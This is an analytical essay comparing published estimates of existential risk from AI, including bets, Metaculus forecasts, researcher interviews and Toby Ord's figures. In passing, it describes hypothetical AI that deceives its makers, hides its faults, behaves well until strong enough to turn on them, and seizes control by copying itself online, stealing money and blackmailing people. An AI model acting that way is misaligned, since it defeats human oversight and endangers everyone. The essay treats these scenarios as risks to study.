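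The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on the post how the bet differed from any other loan. Another commenter thought the main uncertainty was whether both men would remember to settle the bet. At a 2% interest rate, a 10% chance that nobody collects the debt lowers the break-even probability from 35% to 28%.

Yudkowsky gave a different reason for betting, so the bet doesn't show that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 28% or 35%. In a comment on the post, he said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his. He jokingly proposed using Caplan's talent for winning bets and his own for losing them to save the world. He wrote that the idea behind the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", but added that people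 might draw conclusions from his gut feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for. This suggests that he was pessimistic about the 2020s, though he didn't give a number.

An older bet may be better evidence of his views. A commenter on the same post reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky profits on average only if the chance of both happening is below 1%. If he took the bet seriously, he thought either that such a machine was very unlikely or, much more plausibly, that the world was very unlikely to survive one.

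In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan noted that although Yudkowsky had "legions of disciples", nobody else had tried to make the same bet until Greg Colburn accepted one. Some of those disciples may have been less sure of doom than they sounded, but $100 is also a small reward for keeping track of a debt for years.

### Why points and money are weak incentives here

A forecasting site's main advantage over a survey is supposed to be the score. Metaculus aims to use "proper" scoring rules, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. A common one is the logarithmic score. Someone who believes an event has probability *p*, and reports *q*, expects to score

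*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be around to receive the first part of the score. The second part, (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), is highest when *q* is as low as possible. A forecaster who believed that the chance of extinction was 30%, and who cared only about points, should therefore have entered 1%.

A half-joking comment on the extinction question recommended this. Few people probably acted on it, because the points have almost no value either way. In a later discussion, one forecaster estimated a chance of around one in ten thousand that a user would be alive in 2100 and still interested in the score, with Metaculus still running. The scoring rule probably did not lower the answers much, but it cannot have made them much more accurate either.

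Another problem is that Metaculus scores a conditional question only if its condition is met, so forecasters can earn points on the second step of the Ragnarök series only if a tenth of humanity has died. If the answer to the third step is "yes", at most about one forecaster in twenty will be alive to see the result, assuming forecasters survive at the same rate as everyone else.

Real money would not solve this. Rowe and Beard credit Toby Ord with pointing out that a bet on extinction makes little sense because it would never pay out. Paying in advance, as Caplan did, avoids that problem, but over long periods the interest rate affects the price much more than the risk of extinction does. Suppose a market sold a contract that paid $1, adjusted for inflation, if humans were still alive in 80 years. At a real interest rate of 2%, a trader who put the risk of extinction at 1% would value it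 at 20.3 cents, and one who put it at 10% would value it at 18.5 cents. If the interest rate rose to 2.12%, the first trader would also value it at 18.5 cents.

Ord suggested instead betting on near misses and using those to estimate the risk of extinction. Rowe and Beard think this could help with asteroids, where small and large events follow a known pattern, but much less with new dangers. AI has no such pattern to extrapolate from.

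Forecasters also have little reason to revise their answers to the extinction question, because an out-of-date forecast loses them no points until 2100. The steady 1% may therefore reflect either settled opinion or neglect. Forecasters can also see one another's answers, and Rowe and Beard suspect that this discourages people whose views are far from the crowd's. Track records do not help much here, because they come from questions that have already been settled, and nobody has shown that people who are good at forecasting the next twelve months are also good at forecasting the next eighty years.

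Most of these objections apply to surveys too. Nobody scores survey respondents, and they have even less reason to revise their answers. Without a working incentive, Metaculus therefore loses much of its advantage over a survey but is no worse than one. Rowe and Beard rated prediction markets "medium" for rigour, the same as simple averages of expert opinion and above the "low" they gave to one person's judgment.

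The forecasts on Metaculus and the bet are also dated, public and precisely worded. Two Metaculus users who both enter 1% are at least forecasting the same event by the same deadline, unlike two respondents to the 2016 survey who both wrote 5%. The site keeps a history of the figures, so anyone can see whether opinion changed after a new AI system came out. Caplan and Yudkowsky should know on 1 January 2030 which of them has won.

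## Personal estimates by researchers and public figures

Many of the best-known estimates from these years came from interviews or talks rather than from surveys, models or forecasting sites. The table lists the main ones, along with one from 2014. "Longtermists" are people who give great weight to the distant future and therefore put a high priority on preventing existential catastrophes. "Unaligned" AI has goals that differ from what its makers or humanity want.

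| Who and when | What the figure is for | What it assumes | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong, 2014 | Humanity does not survive | Somebody builds AI | 33–50% |
| Elon Musk, November 2017 | People fail to make AI safe | Nothing stated | 90–95% |
| Rohin Shah, August 2019 | Unaligned AI causes human extinction | No further help from longtermists | about 10% |
| Adam Gleave, August 2019 | AI poses a "significant risk of harm" | Somebody builds advanced AI, with no extra safety work | 60–70% |
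| Paul Christiano, 2019 | Share of the future's expected value lost because AI is unaligned | Nothing stated | about 10% |
| Will MacAskill, January 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause this century | Nothing stated | 1% |
| Stuart Armstrong, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Depends on the phrasing | 5–30% |
| Buck Shlegeris, April 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Nothing stated | 50% |
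| Rohin Shah, April 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Longtermists keep working on it | about 5% |

The percentages range from 1% to 95%, but ranking them by size would be misleading. Gleave gave 60–70% and Shah gave 10%, for example, though their views were fairly similar.

### Figures given in passing

Musk was speaking to employees of Neuralink, his company for connecting brains to computers, after showing them a documentary about AI. He put the chance of success at perhaps 5–10%, according to a Rolling Stone article quoted by The Independent. A journalist added in brackets that "success" meant making AI safe. The 90–95% in the table is 100% minus Musk's figure. In the reported remarks, he did not explain what would happen if the attempt failed.

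Some journalists filled that gap themselves. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk warns there's only a small chance artificial intelligence won't kill us all* (2017) turned his remark into an estimate of the probability of extinction. But Musk was also worried about who would control AI. He complained that only a few companies were leading its development, naming Facebook, Google, Amazon and "arguably" Apple, and feared that they would end up with "extreme" power. Permanent rule by one of those companies might be an existential catastrophe even though humanity would survive. In October 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Either he had become much more hopeful or he was estimating the probability of a different outcome.

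Armstrong, who co-wrote the Global Challenges Foundation report with the 0–10% range, gave three figures of his own in a 2014 interview. He first put humanity's chance of survival at two-thirds, then lowered it to 50% for AI that was "actually superintelligent" and gave 60% for AI in general. The corresponding chances of not surviving are about 33%, 50% and 40%. He said his number "fluctuates a lot".

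In 2020 he gave a range of 5–30%, "depending on how the problem is phrased". This was lower than his 2014 figure, even though he was now talking about existential risk, which is a broader category than not surviving and should have produced a higher figure if nothing else had changed. He may have become more hopeful, or the 2020 range may allow for the chance that nobody builds such AI. Perhaps neither figure was very stable, which would fit his remark about fluctuation.

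On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, put the probability of existential catastrophe this century from all causes at 1%, so his figure for AI can't have been above 1%. Shah later commented that his own estimate differed greatly from MacAskill's, but that after talking it through he thought they agreed on most things except how to combine the considerations.

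It is easy to see how this could happen. MacAskill had argued in 2019 that any given century is unlikely to be the most influential in history, so he was starting from a low expectation. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 1%, and they agree that the arguments about AI should multiply the odds by ten. The first ends up at about 1% and the second at about 9%. They would agree about everything to do with AI and still differ by a factor of nine. (The starting points are illustrative, not MacAskill's or Shah's.)

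### Warnings without a number

Some of the people most associated with AI risk gave no percentage for it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?", but the book gives no probability. Aird's database includes Bostrom's 2002 estimate of at least 25% for existential disaster from all causes. Bostrom did not break that figure down by cause, so it can't serve as an estimate for AI.

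Yudkowsky came closer to giving a probability but did not state one. In March 2016 he wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AI passed the hardest possible version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. This implies a high probability of disaster, or at least of upheaval, once such an AI exists. His bet with Caplan the following year did not make his estimate more precise.

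In 2015, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI until that year, wrote that a popular article had understated how pessimistic some of the people worried about superintelligence were. He thought many of them were roughly 65–85% confident that it would lead to human extinction. He did not name them or say how he knew, so the figure is weak evidence. But a list that omits these people because they never published a percentage makes opinion at the time look more hopeful than it was.

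### What the interviewees of 2019 were estimating

In the late summer of 2019, AI Impacts interviewed several people about why they were fairly hopeful. Bergal (2019) called the interviews an "AI optimism project" in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*. The interviewees included Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI; Shah and Gleave, doctoral students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley; and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had written about the future of AI for years.

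In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), the interviewers asked Shah how likely things were to go well "by default", without further safety research by people like them. He first answered "80 to 90%", then settled on 90%, though he protested that this felt far too confident for a question about the future. Later in the interview, he clarified that in this scenario the field of AI safety disappears, but its existing work remains, and there are still conscientious researchers who would have worked on such problems anyway.

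The remaining 10% covers less than the question did because, according to a note in the transcript, Shah was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than our own. That excludes deliberate misuse and, apparently, a future in which people gradually hand the economy over to machines and lose their say in it, which Shah thought was "totally possible". When asked afterwards about bad futures without extinction, such as one in which AI locks in mistaken values, he said his answer could be above 90% or close to zero depending on how one defined humanity's "actual" values.

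Shah reached his 5% estimate by supposing that longtermists could halve a risk that would be 10% without them. He described the 5% as "very made up", even more so than the 10%. He also said that at another time of day he might have put the chance of avoiding catastrophe without longtermists at 80% or 95% instead of 90%, though probably not at 70% or 99%. That range corresponds to a risk of between 5% and 20%.

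Christiano estimated that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, which is not the same as a 10% probability of catastrophe. The implied probability depends on how bad the outcome would be. It is 10% if an unaligned AI would leave a future worth nothing, 20% if the future would keep half its value, and could be below 10% if the outcome would be worse than having no future at all, for example because of widespread suffering. Christiano called the 10% "kind of a random number" and warned his interviewers that all his numbers were made up and would be different if they asked again.

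In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Bergal asked Gleave to imagine a world without a separate AI safety movement and estimate the chance that advanced AI "poses a significant risk of harm". He gave 60–70%, assuming somebody builds such AI. He thought the figure might fall to 30–40% if the safety community kept growing at its current pace, and to 10–20% in the best case.

Gleave's figures are probabilities that there is a risk. If a "significant risk" means a one in ten chance of catastrophe, 65% comes to a 6.5% chance (0.65 × 0.10), plus whatever small risk remains in the other cases. If it means an even chance, the result is about 33%. Gleave did not say which he had in mind, or whether "harm" had to be permanent. Earlier in the same interview he said he was "reasonably optimistic" that things would work out without a safety community, which is hard to reconcile with a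 60–70% chance of catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, an early draft, puts his three figures in the same column as other people's estimates of extinction and existential catastrophe. The wording beside them is correct, but a reader who looks only at the numbers would mistake him for one of the most pessimistic people on the list.

Gleave also estimated how hard the problem might be. He gave about 10% to the possibility that any AI not designed from mathematical principles is unsafe and actively deceives its makers, a view he associated with MIRI. He thought that probably nothing could be done in that case. He gave 20–30% to the possibility that people would solve the problem anyway unless they were completely careless. In the remaining cases, safety work might make the difference. His best-case figure of 10–20% is close to the 10% he gave the hopeless case, and he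 said much of his uncertainty came from not knowing how hard the problem was.

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thought it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and could use the resources for something else in the meantime. The published summary of the interview gives no probability of catastrophe. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reported a much later estimate from Hanson of less than 1%, but only for the narrower event that a rapid takeoff ends the world.

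### Gradual progress, and 70% without it

Shah gave most weight to the argument that AI would improve gradually, meaning without big jumps, though perhaps quickly. AI twice as capable as a human might be followed fairly soon by AI three times as capable, and then four. People could therefore learn from one generation of systems before they had to deal with the next. On this view, an AI is likely to fail in a way that doesn't cause extinction before any AI is able to cause it.

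He was much less hopeful about a world in which the best AI was below human level one week and 10,000 times beyond it the next, and put the chance of doom there at "70% ... or something, maybe more". He trusted this figure less than his others because he couldn't picture such a world.

Shah reconsidered in 2020 and said that his pessimism about sudden progress should perhaps add about 5 percentage points to his 10%, and about 4 to his 5%. One can work out roughly what this implies. If the risk is 10% when progress is gradual and 70% when it is sudden, a total of 15% requires about an 8% chance of sudden progress:

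0.92 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.70 = 0.148.

Someone who accepted both of Shah's conditional figures but thought sudden progress 30% likely would get an overall estimate of 28%. Much of the disagreement between Shah and more pessimistic researchers could therefore come from how likely they think sudden progress is.

Gleave thought a sudden jump extremely unlikely. He argued that AI had advanced by accumulating tricks and computing power, and he saw no sign of a single insight that would transform the field. He also doubted that computing power would suddenly surge, since rich organisations were already spending billions of dollars on it. Whoever trained a very capable system would probably have trained others nearly as capable beforehand. The one exception he allowed was that combining many narrow systems might make them far more powerful. He also thought very fast growth was plausible, with the economy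 doubling in six months before it had ever doubled in two years. Growth that fast would be gradual in Shah's sense but might leave people only months to react, which weakens the argument somewhat.

Hanson's optimism also depended on smooth progress, or what he called a lack of "lumpiness", but his timelines were much longer. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, reports that he thought human-level AI was a century away, perhaps several, and suspects that this explains much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. Timelines that long would also make any estimate of catastrophe by 2100 very low. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, a reader's reply, disagrees with "almost all of it", starting with how quickly the transition to superhuman AI might happen.

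### Noticing problems and fixing them

Gradual progress helps only if people respond to the warnings, and Shah expected that they would. He pointed out that researchers did a great deal of work on fairness once they noticed that AI systems could be unfair to some groups. Companies kept using unfair systems in the meantime, but he thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. He presumed that nobody would accept the same tradeoff with a system that might kill everyone.

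He knew that several people would disagree because they thought developers would patch the visible symptom, release the system again and hope for the best. The fairness example doesn't settle the disagreement, because a burst of research doesn't mean the problem was solved.

A harder case is an AI that hides its faults. Shah had trouble imagining how AI could cause extinction without deceiving people, since they would otherwise notice and turn it off. But he would have been very surprised if no earlier, weaker system had been caught trying to deceive people. He said he had no particular argument that this couldn't happen and hadn't worked out why others expected it.

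A colleague later suggested to Shah that people might well catch an early AI in a deception and then wrongly believe they had fixed the problem, because the next system would be better at hiding it. Only one well-funded team would have to make this mistake. Shah replied that shareholders, governments, laws and public opinion would restrain such a team, and that people are generally quite averse to risk. He conceded that this did not rule the scenario out. They disagreed about how likely it was, though Shah thought perhaps not by much.

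Shah also expected AI to become easier to understand as it grew more powerful. Image classifiers at the time used some odd concepts (he mentioned a detector for "lemon tennis balls") because they had learned from a narrow set of pictures. He thought a system that learned from a much wider range of tasks would come to rely on concepts that people also find useful, such as objects, causes and deception. Researchers might then find the part of a network that responds when one person in a conversation is trying to deceive another.

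He described this as mostly intuition. The same colleague pointed out that many honest systems would also have a concept of deception, so finding that concept in an AI would not show that the AI was deceiving anyone. Shah agreed and said he had meant the example only as a reason to think the problem might be easier than it looked.

Shah also expected AI developers to be careful, even if the United States and China believed themselves to be in a race, because extinction would be as bad for the developers as for everyone else. He contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can use without suffering from the explosion itself.

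Developers' own interest in avoiding a catastrophe gives them a reason for some caution, but probably for less than the danger deserves. A company or country that takes a risk with everyone's lives bears only a small part of the possible loss, and it may get most of the profit. Shah accepted this and gave it as his reason for working in the field. He thought the acceptable risk from an unselfish point of view was certainly below 1%, far less than the 10% he estimated. Incentives also encourage caution only if developers know that their system is dangerous, and they may not. Gleave was less comfortable about the race. He said that more rivalry between the United States and China would make him more worried, and he was sad to see politicians encouraging it when the two countries were hardly competing directly.

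### How good the case for danger was

Gleave's main reason for optimism was that he didn't find the arguments for danger very convincing. When his interviewers asked him to weigh his reasons, he gave this one about 40%. He gave 20% to the likelihood that AI researchers would solve the problems in the ordinary course of their work, and 15–20% to the likelihood that they would give the problems more attention later.

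Gleave thought that people too often went straight from "superintelligent" to "everybody dies". He argued that to destroy humanity, an AI would have to outwit all of humanity working against it, not just one clever person. People would know a lot about how it worked, and it would start without property or legal protection. He could imagine an AI getting around these obstacles, because people might hand it a lot of power or civilisation might be more fragile than it looks. He said he would worry more about AI if it turned out that one malevolent and very intelligent human could kill everybody.

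Shah doubted that AI systems would be designed the way the classic arguments assume. Those arguments describe an AI with two separate parts, an objective and a general intelligence that will pursue whatever objective it receives, so a badly written objective leads to disaster. Shah thought that modern systems instead acquired a jumble of habits that had worked well in training, much as evolution gave humans a jumble of drives, and that such systems might be less single-minded about gaining power. He said this mostly lowered his confidence in the arguments for danger and did not give him an argument for safety. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he still didn't see a "particularly compelling argument" that catastrophe is what happens by default.

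The point about jumbled habits can also support the opposite conclusion. An AI's makers can look for and correct mistakes in its goals more easily if the goals are in one place than if they are spread through many habits.

Christiano took the arguments for danger more seriously but saw many ways to avoid catastrophe. An AI with the wrong goals might behave well until it was strong enough to turn on its makers, and nobody can define good behaviour precisely enough to select for it. But there may be no problem, a little effort may solve it, or people may agree not to build the dangerous systems. He gave each of these a decent probability, and any one of them would be enough. If there were three escape routes, each with an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that all of them failed would be 12.5%. They would probably not be independent, since people who underestimated the problem would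 be bad at both solving it and agreeing to stop, and the chance that all three failed would then be higher.

He also thought it unlikely from the start that any one thing would reduce the future's value by 10%, because there can't be many such things. If there were a hundred, only about one part in 38,000 of the value would remain (0.9¹⁰⁰). Not everyone found this persuasive. The argument limits how many dangers of this size there can be, but AI is an obvious candidate to be one of them.

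Both Christiano and Gleave named evidence that would change their minds. AI Impacts reports that Christiano would watch whether future AI systems became deceptive and how they responded to simple oversight. Gleave wanted to see whether training ever produced an "inner optimizer", a goal-seeking process that develops inside the one the designers set up. Nobody had demonstrated one at the time, and he admitted that asking for a demonstration was slightly unfair, since the problem might appear only in very advanced AI.

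### Who counted as an optimist

AI Impacts picked these people because they were hopeful, so their figures can't show what AI safety researchers in general believed. Bergal told Gleave that she had been talking to people who were "more optimistic than a lot of people in the community". When AI Impacts published Shah's interview, it called his 90% figure "unusually large". A reader asked for evidence of this, and worried that such remarks could persuade newcomers that all the experts were gloomier than they were. Bergal answered that the impression came from conversations, mostly with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were worried about AI.

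The choice of people also biases the set the other way, toward higher estimates, because Shah, Gleave and Christiano had all chosen to work on AI safety, which people who see no danger rarely do. Shah said he was optimistic compared with AI alignment researchers but might be pessimistic compared with the general public. The survey of machine learning researchers that began in September 2019, a few weeks after his interview, found a median estimate of 2% for an extremely bad outcome if human-level AI is built. Shah's estimate was higher, at 5%, even though he counted only unaligned AI and the survey question covered every kind of disaster.

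Whether a researcher counted as an optimist or a pessimist depended on the comparison group, even within the field. In 2020, Shah guessed that the median estimate at MIRI was around 50%, which would make his own 5% optimistic there, but that he would be on the pessimistic side at the Future of Humanity Institute. Two of the four interviewees came from the same research centre, so the interviewees were not independent of one another.

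### Shlegeris's 50% and Shah's 5%

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, published on 16 April 2020, Shah and the MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris reviewed two years of research and estimated the existential risk from AI. Shlegeris, who was much more worried than Shah, gave 50%.

The tenfold gap is surprising given how much they agreed on. Shlegeris complained early on that Shah was making the older arguments for AI risk sound worse than they were, but both thought those arguments were right in spirit and flawed as written. Both had also given up the argument that any rational agent acts as if it were maximising some measure of value and will therefore seek power. The flaw in that argument is that every possible behaviour maximises some measure, including, as Shah pointed out, the behaviour of a robot that only twitches.

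Aird's database also records Shlegeris's estimates on narrower questions, which help show where the disagreement lies. He gave about a 30% chance that "the first thing we try just works" and nobody needs to solve an alignment problem. He gave another 30% to researchers having good "competitive" techniques in time, meaning ways to make AI safe that cost so little extra that everyone would be willing to use them. He thought that if progress was fast, only such techniques would prevent a catastrophe. He added that "maybe I'm being really dumb" and that he had not updated these numbers since changing his mind about some of the assumptions behind them.

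If those two ways of being safe are independent, the chance that neither comes through is

0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, or 49%.

This is almost exactly his overall figure. Getting to 50% from there requires assuming that nearly every world without a lucky start or a good technique ends in catastrophe, or that a few of those worlds avoid it while some of the apparently safe ones do not.

Shah could have accepted both of the 30% figures and still estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe if he believed that about one in ten of the remaining worlds ends in catastrophe, since 0.49 × 0.10 is about 0.05. Shlegeris suspected that Shah was less confident than Shlegeris himself about having good techniques in time. If Shah's figure for that was 10% instead of 30%, 63% of worlds would lack both kinds of safety, and only about one in twelve of those could end in catastrophe for his estimate to stay at 5%.

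On this reconstruction, the two men disagreed mainly about what happens when AI is not safe from the start and researchers have no easy general solution. Shah expected ordinary developers to fix each problem as it appeared. Shlegeris was much less sure they would get the chance, particularly if progress was fast. A smaller part of the gap may come from differences in what they were estimating, because Shah's 5% excluded misuse and other dangers that do not involve unaligned AI. Including the 4 percentage points he later added for sudden progress shrinks the gap from a factor of ten to a factor of between five and six.

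## Toby Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten. The estimate is unconditional and runs to about 2120. Ord had helped start the effective altruism movement, and his book went on sale in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March. He had thought about his estimate for years and published it in a table, while most of the interview figures from 2019 and 2020 were rough answers to an interviewer's question.

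### AI beside the other dangers

Ord also estimated the risk from ten other sources. The table gives his figures as Aird recorded them.

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin (such as dystopias and nanotechnology) | 1 in 50 |
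| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

If the dangers are independent, the separate figures combine to about 18%, which is close enough to one in six (17%) for numbers this round. AI accounts for more than half of the total. The other dangers combine to about 9%.

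In an interview published that month, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord explained that he dates a catastrophe from when humanity loses its potential, which may be long before people die. An AI that took control in 2115 would therefore count toward his estimate, even if most of the harm came after 2120.

He also explained his figure for nuclear war, one in 1,000. He gave a full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance of happening within the century and a 2% chance of ending humanity's potential if it happened. His corresponding figures for AI more intelligent than humanity were 50% and 20%. Both are ten times as high, which is why he thought AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war.

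Ord had better evidence for natural dangers than for AI, which has no comparable track record. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of surviving this long would be about two in a billion (0.99²⁰⁰⁰), so the natural risk must be much lower than 1% per century. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, noticed that Ord's estimates were highest for the least familiar dangers, and Ord agreed that there was "a strong connection". Part of the difference between AI and asteroids in his table therefore reflects how much less is known about the risk from AI.

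The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Book Review* praised the depth and scholarship of *The Precipice* but criticised Ord for believing too strongly in the resilience of civilisation. If the criticism is right, his figures for nuclear war and climate change should be higher, and his figure for AI would stand out less.

### How exact the figures are

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the numbers were his own judgments and that no reader of the book would be compelled to share them. He gave them anyway because it seemed "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book about these risks and describe them only as "serious" or "severe", since a one-in-a-million risk can also be serious.

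In the caption to his table, Ord warns that the figures show only the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aird's first reaction to Ord's margin of error was "Only a factor of 3?!" Aird thought that even someone who had studied the subject for a decade might not know how many zeros to put on the end of such numbers, and added in the comments that Ord had argued in earlier papers that people should allow for mistakes in their own models. A commenter suggested that Ord had rounded to the nearest power of ten, which allows an error of up to a factor of √10, or about 3.2, in either direction. Rounding would explain figures like one in 1,000, but not one in 30 or one in 50.

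The risk from AI can be at most ten times Ord's figure, since that would make catastrophe certain, but it could be a hundred or a thousand times lower.

### Fifty percent times twenty percent

Ord told his interviewers that one can divide the 10% into two parts. He saw about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years. If they do, he gave humanity an 80% chance of coming through the change still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance of losing control:

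0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, or 10%.

He introduced this with the words "you can look at my 10% as", so the two parts may explain a judgment he had already made rather than show how he arrived at it.

Ord based the 50% partly on his own knowledge of the field (his first degree was in computer science) and partly on other people's views. He said that the typical AI expert and the public both give about 50% for this century. The book's evidence of expert opinion comes from the 2016 survey, in which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, Ord's adaptation of the chapter for the magazine Nautilus, uses the same date.

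Taken at face value, that forecast supports a higher number than Ord's. If HLMI has an even chance of arriving by 2061, it must have a better than even chance of arriving by 2120, and using 75% instead of 50% would give a result of 15%. But when the survey asked instead about machines taking over all occupations, respondents gave an even chance only by 2138, a date Ord reports in a note. His even chance by about 2120 falls between the two dates. That is a sensible way to use a survey whose answers depended so much on the wording, although Ord did not describe his figure as a compromise. The newspaper readers in Walsh's survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2039, which would support a higher number.

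Ord's argument for the 20% starts from a comparison with other species, not from a survey. Humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, decide what happens to the Earth because they are better at thinking, communicating and working together. If people build something that surpasses them in these abilities, they give up the advantage that put them in control.

The book's explanation of why AI could be hard to control resembles Stuart Russell's argument in the 2016 survey, applied to a system trained to maximise a reward. Nobody can write down everything people value as a reward, or reliably infer it from their behaviour, so the system would pursue a flawed version of those values. A very intelligent system would also have reason to hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it. It would not need robots, because it could copy itself across the internet, steal money, and get people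 to do physical work by paying, tricking or blackmailing them.

These arguments describe how humanity could lose control, but they give no reason to put the chance at 20% rather than 2% or 60%. Ord relied on the views of the people trying to solve the problem for that number. He said they were "finding it extremely difficult" and were "not that hopeful about it", so he could not see how anyone could be much more than 80% confident of success. These researchers know the problem best, but they had also chosen to work on it, perhaps because they were already worried about it.

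Ord therefore used one group of experts for the 50% and another for the 20%. He quotes the 2016 survey's median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI and calls it remarkable, but does not use it in his calculation. Replacing the 20% with 5% would lower his estimate from one in ten to one in 40, so three quarters of it depends on trusting his own judgment and that of safety researchers over that of the typical machine learning researcher.

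### Where to start without evidence

Koehler asked whether it would be better to start with a low estimate and raise it only on strong evidence. Ord would instead start with a chance of "somewhere between 5% and 95%" that humans lose control once something more intelligent exists. He thought starting near zero and demanding proof was useful in science, where it guards against false positives, but he did not think a rational person should form beliefs that way.

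*The Precipice* describes the same disagreement at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. Everyone there agreed to make "conservative assumptions" about progress in AI, but half meant assuming that progress would be slow, and half meant preparing for the danger to come early.

The starting estimate matters a great deal when there is so little evidence to change it. Ord's starting range already excludes 1%. James Fodor, who published a long critique of the book that spring, pointed out that people have long predicted the end of the world and have a poor record. Someone who starts from that record will begin far below 5%, and Ord's reply does not show that this would be irrational.

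Koehler also objected that it was a strong claim to say people had a one in five chance of ruining their own future by building something whose dangers they could see. If the danger were obvious, surely nobody would switch the machine on. Ord answered that countries had built nuclear arsenals even though, and partly because, using them would mean mutual destruction. He also expected the evidence about AI to stay unclear. Some developers would put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those who thought it was small would be the ones to go ahead.

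Ord described his estimate as the average of a broad range. Someone who thought the chance of losing control was equally likely to be 2% or 38% would also answer 20%, but would change that answer a lot after learning which was right. Ord said that high estimates for uncertain risks could change the most with the least new evidence.

### Changing one number at a time

The table shows how the result moves. Ord's own estimate is in the row for 50% and the column for 20%.

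| Chance that AI more intelligent than humanity arrives | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control | 50% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |
| 75% | 3.75% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 19% | 47.5% |

If the chance that such AI will arrive rises to 95% and nothing else changes, Ord's estimate rises from 10% to 19%. Certainty that it will arrive would only double his estimate, to 20%. Changing the chance of losing control can affect the estimate much more, moving it anywhere from zero to 50% when the chance of arrival is 50%.

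Ord's estimate covers a century, so a delay of ten or twenty years in the arrival of AGI makes little difference to it. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and someone who agrees can still think it almost certain to arrive by 2120.

The chance of arrival and the chance of losing control would probably change together, since an earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare. If new evidence raised the first to 95% and the second to 25%, the total risk would be about 24%. But researchers who have advanced systems to study may find them easier to control than Ord feared, so the total could fall even if arrival seemed more likely.

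### Two bullets in the gun

Ord expected governments and researchers to take the dangers more seriously as AI and biotechnology matured, especially after some near misses, and his published figures, including the total of one in six, allow for this. If humanity went on mostly ignoring the risks, his guess for the total was about one in three. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expected humanity to remove one, and thought that with a real effort it could remove both.

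Ord gave the one in three only for all dangers together. Aird's database, which lists Ord's other estimates in detail, has no business-as-usual figure for AI alone, but a rough range can be calculated. If the expected response does not change the risk from AI, the figure is still 10%. If AI accounts for the whole difference between one in six and one in three, it is about 27%. If every risk doubles without the response, it is about 20%. A reasonable guess, though not Ord's own, is near 20%, since AI and engineered pandemics were the two dangers he named when he explained why people would react.

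Ord preferred the lower figures as his headline estimates because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that spending on safety stays the same or that it keeps growing at the same rate. An estimate that doesn't assume business as usual avoids this problem, but making one requires predicting how people will respond to warnings, including Ord's own.

The difference matters when comparing Ord's estimate with others. Shah's 5%, which allows for further work by longtermists, is the one to compare with Ord's one in ten. Shah, however, compared it with Ord's 20%, because he thought his own estimate would be only slightly higher if he assumed that AGI arrives this century. He thought the resulting fourfold difference was "really not very much" given how uncertain they both were.

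### What "unaligned AI" covers

Aird could not find an exact definition of "unaligned AI" in the book, and listed five kinds of trouble that it might include:

- an AI that is not trying to do what its operators want, and may seize power
- an AI that is trying to do what they want, but makes a catastrophic mistake
- an AI that obeys its operators, who use it against everybody else
- an AI that follows the values people think they hold, when those values turn out to be mistaken
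- AI that causes danger as a side effect, for instance by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

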